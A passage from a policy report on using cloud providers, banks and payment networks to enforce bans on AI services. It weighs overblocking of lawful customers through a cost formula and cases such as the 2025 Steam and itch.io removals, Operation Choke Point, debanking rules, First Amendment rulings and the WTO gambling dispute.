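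Other proposals focus on customers who rent large amounts of computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require cloud companies to verify customers before renting them computing power above a set threshold, keep logs tied to their identities, and report suspicious activity. Regulators would inspect the records. The paper models this system on banking and cites the US Treasury's $1.3 billion fine against TD Bank in 2024 for failures in its customer checks. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), from Vanderbilt University, also proposes know-your-customer requirements and includes sample legislation. Neither proposal would do much to stop a criminal who rents only seven chips, because both are aimed at larger customers.

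According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, California's SB 1047 bill would have placed obligations on companies that provide computing power as well as on developers and auditors. It never became law. The state's later law on advanced models, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act bind only developers.

Refusing service is the easy part technically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates cloud companies' ability to suspend accounts and limit access to chips as usable now. It also reviews designs for chips that would stop working unless someone regularly renewed a digital licence. These designs could in principle restrict people who run models on their own machines, but they remain largely theoretical, and Huawei would have no reason to build an American licence requirement into its chips.

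The threat of financial sanctions is the closest thing to a payment duty. In July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government could sanction Chinese AI companies found to have trained their models on the stolen output of American models. Some officials also suggested using emergency powers to restrict commercial transactions involving Chinese models. If the Treasury imposed full blocking sanctions on Moonshot, American banks would have to refuse its payments, much as Norwegian banks refuse payments to listed gambling accounts. People who had already downloaded Moonshot's Kimi K3 could still run it without paying the company.

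## Costs to lawful users and legal limits on the duties

A duty to cut off banned customers also leads companies to refuse some lawful ones, as some American payment companies did with lawful gambling. Free-speech law, trade law and new fair-banking rules limit how far a government can push companies towards such refusals.

### Why a careful company refuses too many customers

Suppose that a payment company earns m dollars a year from a seller. It thinks there is a chance p that the seller runs a banned service, and it would pay a penalty F if that were true. Keeping the seller makes financial sense only if

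m > p × F

Mastercard can fine an acquiring bank $200,000 for each offending seller. A bank that earns $400 a year from a small shop therefore has a financial reason to drop it if the bank thinks the chance of an offence is above one in 500. If 500 shops each carried slightly more than that risk, the bank would drop them all, losing about 499 lawful shops to avoid one offender. A seller that brings in $100,000 a year is worth keeping until the chance reaches one in two.

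The $400 figure is invented, and banks can often recover fines from the revenue they hold back, so the real threshold is probably higher. The bank could also investigate, but a few hours of an analyst's time would use up the $400. The formula leaves out the shop's loss, which may be its entire income, so a decision that is sensible for the bank can be bad for others.

### The games that disappeared from Steam and itch.io

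In July 2025 two online game stores removed or hid lawful adult games because they feared losing their payment services. The stores were Valve's Steam, the largest store for PC games, and itch.io, a much smaller marketplace where anyone can publish. No government ordered the removals, so the episode shows how companies react to payment pressure alone.

On 11 July, Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls, published a letter asking six payment companies, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, to stop processing payments for platforms that host games with themes of rape, incest and child sexual abuse. 404 Media reported that Steam banned "certain kinds of adult content" four days later, and that on 23 July itch.io hid every game marked as adult. According to Notebookcheck, itch.io's change affected over 20,000 titles, about 1 percent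 of its more than two million product pages.

The campaign had started with a single game, *No Mercy*, which itch.io had already banned in April. The store explained in *Update on NSFW content* (2025) why it hid so much more. Steam approves every page before it goes on sale, so it could pick out particular games. Creators on itch.io label their own pages, and the store did not trust those labels enough to act only on the worst cases. It also said that a company of its size had little ability to resist. Losing PayPal would have stopped it from paying many creators, including those who had never made an adult game.

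The store gave creators no warning. It began restoring adult pages to search on 31 July, starting with free ones, but it permanently removed others and stopped taking Stripe payments for adult content. Customers could still download most of what they had already bought. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* reported that games with no sexual content that dealt with difficult subjects had also disappeared from search.

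The difference between the two stores fits the formula. Valve could afford to check individual games and was too valuable a customer for most processors to drop. A small AI company that lets users upload their own image models would be in itch.io's position, much as Civitai was when it lost its card processor.

### Who made the decision

Mastercard denied that it had evaluated any game or required restrictions on game stores. Valve gave a different account in GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025), saying that Mastercard had refused to talk to it directly and had instead spoken to payment processors and their acquiring banks. Valve told the processors that since 2018 it had tried to distribute only games that were legal to distribute. The processors rejected this, citing the risk to Mastercard's brand and Mastercard's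 rule against "patently offensive" material.

Stripe said it could not support sexually explicit content because of its banking partners, according to SQ Magazine. Visa's customer service told complainants that the company processes any legal transaction and makes no moral judgements, but that banks must apply extra safeguards to lawful sellers with a higher risk of illegal activity (TweakTown's *Visa responds to backlash over its moral policing of video games*).

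All of these statements could be true. Mastercard's rule can have an effect without Mastercard judging any game, because the acquiring bank faces the fine and will ask the processor to have anything doubtful removed. The processor then passes the request to the store. PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down* pointed out that the games were legal in the United States, though some may have been illegal elsewhere. The developers had no contract with Mastercard or the bank, so they had nobody to appeal to.

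Visa had reacted to legal risk in a similar way three years earlier. In July 2022 an American judge refused to dismiss claims that Visa had helped MindGeek, then the owner of Pornhub, to profit from child sexual abuse material. The judge ruled before Visa had presented any evidence. Within a week, Visa's chief executive announced in *We do not tolerate the use of our network for illegal activity* that Visa cards would work only at MindGeek's studio sites, which feature professional actors. The allegation was serious and restricting service may have been right, but the case shows that a company can start refusing business before it has lost a lawsuit.

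### Operation Choke Point

The best-known American case involving officials is Operation Choke Point, in which the Justice Department began investigating banks that processed payments for fraudulent businesses in 2013. Its legal theory was much the same as the one the FTC later used against Nuvei. In January 2014 Four Oaks Bank, a small North Carolina bank, agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle a case over payments for allegedly fraudulent sellers.

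The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many smaller banks, had published a list of about 30 types of business associated with high-risk payments. The list included Ponzi schemes but also lawful businesses such as gun shops, coin dealers and dating services. For a bank that had read about Four Oaks, the cheapest response was to stop serving every business of a listed type. The FDIC withdrew the list in July 2014, and the Justice Department declared the operation over in 2017.

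People still disagree about how much pressure there was. The White House's *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (2025), an order by President Trump, calls the operation a "systemic means" of pushing banks away from lawful industries. OCC and FDIC's *Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026), a rule that carries out part of the order, is more cautious in its analysis of costs and benefits. It describes reports of "isolated episodes" in which regulators "allegedly" pressured banks. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

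According to the same rule, about 17 percent of the OCC's formal demands that a bank fix a problem since 2016 have mentioned reputation as a main or secondary concern. It was the main concern in only 1.25 percent, and most of the others that mentioned it also listed another kind of risk. This suggests that examiners seldom objected to a customer on reputation alone, but the figures exclude informal remarks and accounts that banks closed because they expected an objection.

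In October 2026 the OCC published a review of the nine largest national banks, covering nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of documents. According to National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices* (2026), the banks had restricted industries including firearms, tobacco, coal and cryptocurrency. They were under pressure from Congress, shareholders, activists and state officials, and each wanted to avoid standing out from the others. The OCC thought the policies might have hurt smaller businesses more, as the formula predicts, because banks made exceptions for lucrative customers.

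The OCC could not say how many customers had lost accounts or what it had cost them. It was also carrying out a presidential order that had already declared the practice widespread. American Banker's *FTC warns payment giants against political debanking* reported that the banks had vehemently denied the accusations. There is good evidence that banks restricted whole industries, but only weak evidence of how many lawful businesses this affected.

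### American rules against refusing lawful customers

The August 2025 order made it US policy that banks should assess each customer individually, using objective measures of risk. It defined "politicized or unlawful debanking" to include refusing customers because of lawful business activities that a financial company disfavours for political reasons. It told regulators to look for companies that had done this and to take action, including fines, where the refusals broke existing law.

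The OCC and FDIC rule took effect on 9 June 2026 (Goodwin, *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use of Reputation Risk*, 2026). It binds the two regulators and leaves banks free to choose their customers. Examiners may no longer press a bank to close an account because of the customer's political views or protected speech, or solely because the customer is in a lawful but disfavoured business. They also may not use money-laundering rules as a pretext for doing so. The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in February 2026 (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule*, 2026).

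These measures do not protect a service that the law prohibits. Under the rule, banks would still have to refuse payments to a foreign AI company on the sanctions list. But a bank examiner who quietly advised banks to avoid a lawful AI image generator would now probably break the rule. The rule therefore limits official pressure on banks to drop services voluntarily much more than it limits a statute or an order that names a banned service.

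In March 2026 the FTC's chairman warned PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard that cutting off customers in ways that conflict with the companies' terms of service or customers' reasonable expectations may break the law. The letters objected to refusals prompted by activists or by "foreign governments seeking to control public discourse". Yet the FTC had also been suing processors such as Nuvei for serving clients they should have known were fraudulent.

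The warning about foreign governments could matter for AI bans. Suppose an EU country orders Visa to stop payments to an American image generator because it lacks the safeguards that EU law requires. If Visa's banks closed the seller's account, American customers would lose a service that might be lawful in the United States, and the FTC could investigate. If the banks declined only European cards, the FTC would have much less reason to object. An order that covers only customers in the issuing country is therefore safer for the payment company, although it does less damage to the provider.

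The Fair Access to Banking Act, a bill in Congress, would go further. It would require banks and payment networks to give a written, quantified reason for refusing a lawful customer, and would let wrongly refused customers sue for three times their damages (PolicyRisk's *Fair Access to Banking Act*). Under the Senate version, large banks that refused lawful customers without objective reasons would face limits on their access to Federal Reserve loans and the clearing system for direct debits. Banks with more than $10 billion in assets would be presumed to be covered, according to PolicyRisk. The summaries show neither version advancing beyond introduction, and each will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

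### When official pressure becomes censorship

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how officials can restrict speech, and American courts have applied it to officials who pressure companies instead of the speaker. The principle goes back to *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission could not ban books, but the distributors stopped selling the titles. The Supreme Court held that this was censorship without the protections of a court.

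*Backpage.com v. Dart* (2015) concerned card payments to Backpage, a classified-advertising site whose adult section carried many adverts for prostitution. In June 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard asking them to stop letting people use their cards on the site, and referred to the federal money-laundering law. Both companies cut Backpage off within days, although Dart had no authority to order them to.

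The federal appeals court in Chicago held that Sheriff Dart's letter to the card companies was a threat and ordered him to stop making such threats. Judge Richard Posner accepted that a sheriff may criticise a website in public, but objected to a sheriff using official power to stop payments for every advert, lawful or unlawful, without proving anything in court. The ruling did not protect Backpage from prosecution. Federal authorities seized the site in April 2018, and its chief executive pleaded guilty to conspiring to facilitate prostitution and launder money.

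In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court considered the conduct of a regulator who had real power over the companies involved. Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator when a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would go easier on unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. She also published letters urging banks and insurers to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the NRA.

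The Court held unanimously that officials cannot coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing views the officials dislike. Judges should consider whether a reasonable company would take the official's words as a threat, given the wording, the official's powers and any mention of consequences. The Court assumed the allegations were true because the case had not yet gone to trial. In July 2025 an appeals court found that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018, which suggests that an official can lose on the constitutional question and still owe no damages.

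A site selling fake nudes of real people would struggle to claim it was being punished for its opinions. But a chatbot produces text on every subject, and people who publish open-weight models may argue that publishing them is speech. If an official privately told a cloud company to drop such a model and mentioned an investigation, *Vullo* would give the publisher a strong case. The attorneys general who wrote to payment companies about nudification in August 2025 made no threat, so their letters are easier to defend. Neither ruling applies to Collective Shout, since the First Amendment restricts only governments.

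### What Antigua won against the United States

Trade law limits bans that fall harder on foreign providers. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with many online gambling companies, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 that American laws shut those companies out. Wickert (2007) describes in *All In, But Left Out* how the WTO's panel agreed that laws such as the Wire Act of 1961 broke American commitments, and rejected the US defense that the laws protected public morals.

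In the 1990s the United States promised to open its market for "other recreational services", and the WTO read this as including gambling, which the United States had not intended. Many WTO members also made broad promises on computer services at that time, long before anyone sold access to chatbots. A country that now bans a foreign AI service could find that it unintentionally committed to opening its market to such services.

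In April 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body overturned part of the panel's decision. It accepted that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals, so the ruling is more favourable to bans than people often assume. But countries relying on this exception must avoid arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination. The United States lost on that point because an American law on horse racing appeared to let domestic companies, but not foreign ones, take bets over the internet. Eighteen months later Congress passed the law on gambling payments, with an exemption for the same horse-race bets.

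Antigua asked for the right to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, but in December 2007 the arbitrators allowed only $21 million, which Antigua could collect by suspending protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property. The United States meanwhile withdrew its commitment on gambling and offered the EU, Canada and Japan other concessions in return. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals, so a country that loses before a panel can block the result by appealing.

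A payment block against foreign nudification services should survive this test if domestic ones face the same ban, as they do in the EU. A country that cut off foreign chatbots for failing safety tests its own companies never had to take would be in much the same position as the United States was over betting on horse races. It could instead invoke trade law's separate exception for national security. A small country may gain little from winning such a case, but retaliation by China or the EU would hurt far more than Antigua's.

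### Identity checks, purchase records and staff time

Customer checks affect privacy even when nobody loses an account. If every small cloud customer has to supply an identity document, each host will hold a collection of documents that hackers would want to steal. In October 2025 the messaging platform Discord announced that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a company that handled its customer support. Users had sent many of these photos to appeal decisions about their age. A ban that relies on identity checks would create more such collections, and most of the documents in them would belong to lawful users.

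Payment records raise a similar problem. A merchant category code for AI image services would let banks block those services more precisely than the general code for adult content does, but it would also mark every lawful purchase from them. In July 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop payment companies from using special codes to track purchases of guns and ammunition (Office of Congressman Riley M. Moore's *Congressman Riley M. Moore's 'Protecting Privacy in Purchases Act' Passes U.S. House* (2026)). Its supporters' privacy argument would apply equally to someone who pays to ask a chatbot about a medical problem.

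Finding each banned service can also take a lot of staff time. In the earlier example of a cloud company with 10,000 tasks, workers had to examine about 510 to find ten banned ones. If each examination took two hours and an hour cost $50, the company would spend about $51,000, or roughly $5,000 per banned service. A large company can afford this, but a small host might close flagged accounts without examining them or leave the market to larger competitors.

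### Political speech and foreign competitors

Once banks and cloud companies have a system for refusing listed customers, a government can add other names to the list. In December 2010 PayPal, Visa and Mastercard stopped donations to WikiLeaks days after it began publishing secret American diplomatic cables, although no court had found that WikiLeaks had broken the law. WikiLeaks said the following year that the blockade had cost it 95 percent of its revenue. In April 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered the local card processor Valitor to resume processing donations to WikiLeaks.

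Payment data can also be used for political purposes. According to the White House order, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 the federal government suggested that banks flag customers whose payments mentioned "Trump" or "MAGA", or who had shopped at certain outdoor stores. The order is a partisan document and does not include the number of people banks flagged. A bank could search payments for the names of AI companies in the same way.

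Foreign competitors are an easier target than political opponents because they have few voters to defend them. A government could define a dangerous AI service so that only foreign ones meet the definition, or could test foreign models first and never test domestic ones. The American rule on renting chips already depends on where the customer has its headquarters. This may be reasonable for military technology, but the same approach to consumer chatbots would be hard to distinguish from protectionism.

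### What the safeguards cost

Publishing a list of banned services is the most direct answer to overblocking. A bank whose duty covers only listed sellers has no legal reason to refuse anyone else, and a lawful business can check that it isn't on the list. However, a new or renamed service stays unblocked until the authority finds it. A public list of nudification sites would also help customers find them. To limit this, the authority could publish the listed companies' names and the reasons for listing them, and send web addresses and account numbers only to the banks and other companies that have to act.

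Court orders answer the free-speech objection better than lists do. Dart's letter would have been much less troubling if a judge had first heard evidence about Backpage. A judge may also be more willing than an agency that reports to a minister to reject a case that is really about politics. But courts are slow, and separate applications for more than a hundred nudification sites, each using several suppliers, would take up a lot of their time. Orders that cover all of an operator's sites, including later copies, would help.

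Notice and appeal protect against simple mistakes. Norway's regulator avoided blocking a bank's internal settlement account only because it asked for comments first. The creators on itch.io had no chance to comment first, and the OCC found that large banks' closure letters often explained very little. Commenters on the OCC and FDIC rule asked for written reasons whenever a bank closes an account, but the agencies decided that a rule about regulators could not require this. Banks often cite the secrecy of their reports on suspicious customers when they don't explain a closure. The OCC and other agencies clarified in September 2026 that banks may still discuss the underlying facts, according to National Law Review.

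A notice period gives the seller time to move, and how much this matters depends on the supplier. Finding a new bank can take weeks, so a warning of about three weeks, as in one recent Norwegian case, lets a seller prepare a replacement without making the block useless. Attack services returned at a new web address within a median of 19 hours, so even a one-day warning to a website could defeat the order. For hosting, it would be better to suspend the service first and hear an appeal within a few days, with compensation if the authority was wrong, although a lawful business would still lose those days of sales.

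Protecting companies that act in good faith can reduce or increase overblocking, depending on which mistake the protection covers. The 2006 American gambling law shields a company from all liability for blocking a payment it reasonably believes is unlawful, which removes the legal risk of refusing a lawful customer by mistake. A law could instead protect a company that followed reasonable procedures but still missed a banned seller. This would lower the expected penalty, p × F, and give the company less reason to drop customers it is unsure about. But a careless company might claim the same protection, so someone would have to inspect its procedures.

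A right to sue for wrongful refusal works from the other side. If a lawful seller could recover L dollars, the bank would keep it as long as

p < (m + L) ÷ (F + L)

With the earlier figures and an L of $10,000, the bank would keep serving the $400 shop until the risk reached about one in 20, up from one in 500. It would also keep more banned sellers. A company facing large penalties for both mistakes might stop serving a whole market if the law allowed it, so this right makes most sense alongside a list or an order specifying what the company must do.

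Treating domestic and foreign providers equally answers the trade objection and part of the worry about political abuse, because a government is less likely to ban something if its own companies would suffer too. But this slows the rule down, since domestic companies will lobby against it and challenge it in court. Equal treatment also makes it harder to act against a provider on the basis of who controls it, which is the main American concern about Chinese models. The proposal in Just Security to test every sufficiently capable model, American or foreign, has both drawbacks, but a government could cut off a foreign developer that refused the test for the same reason that it would cut off a domestic one.
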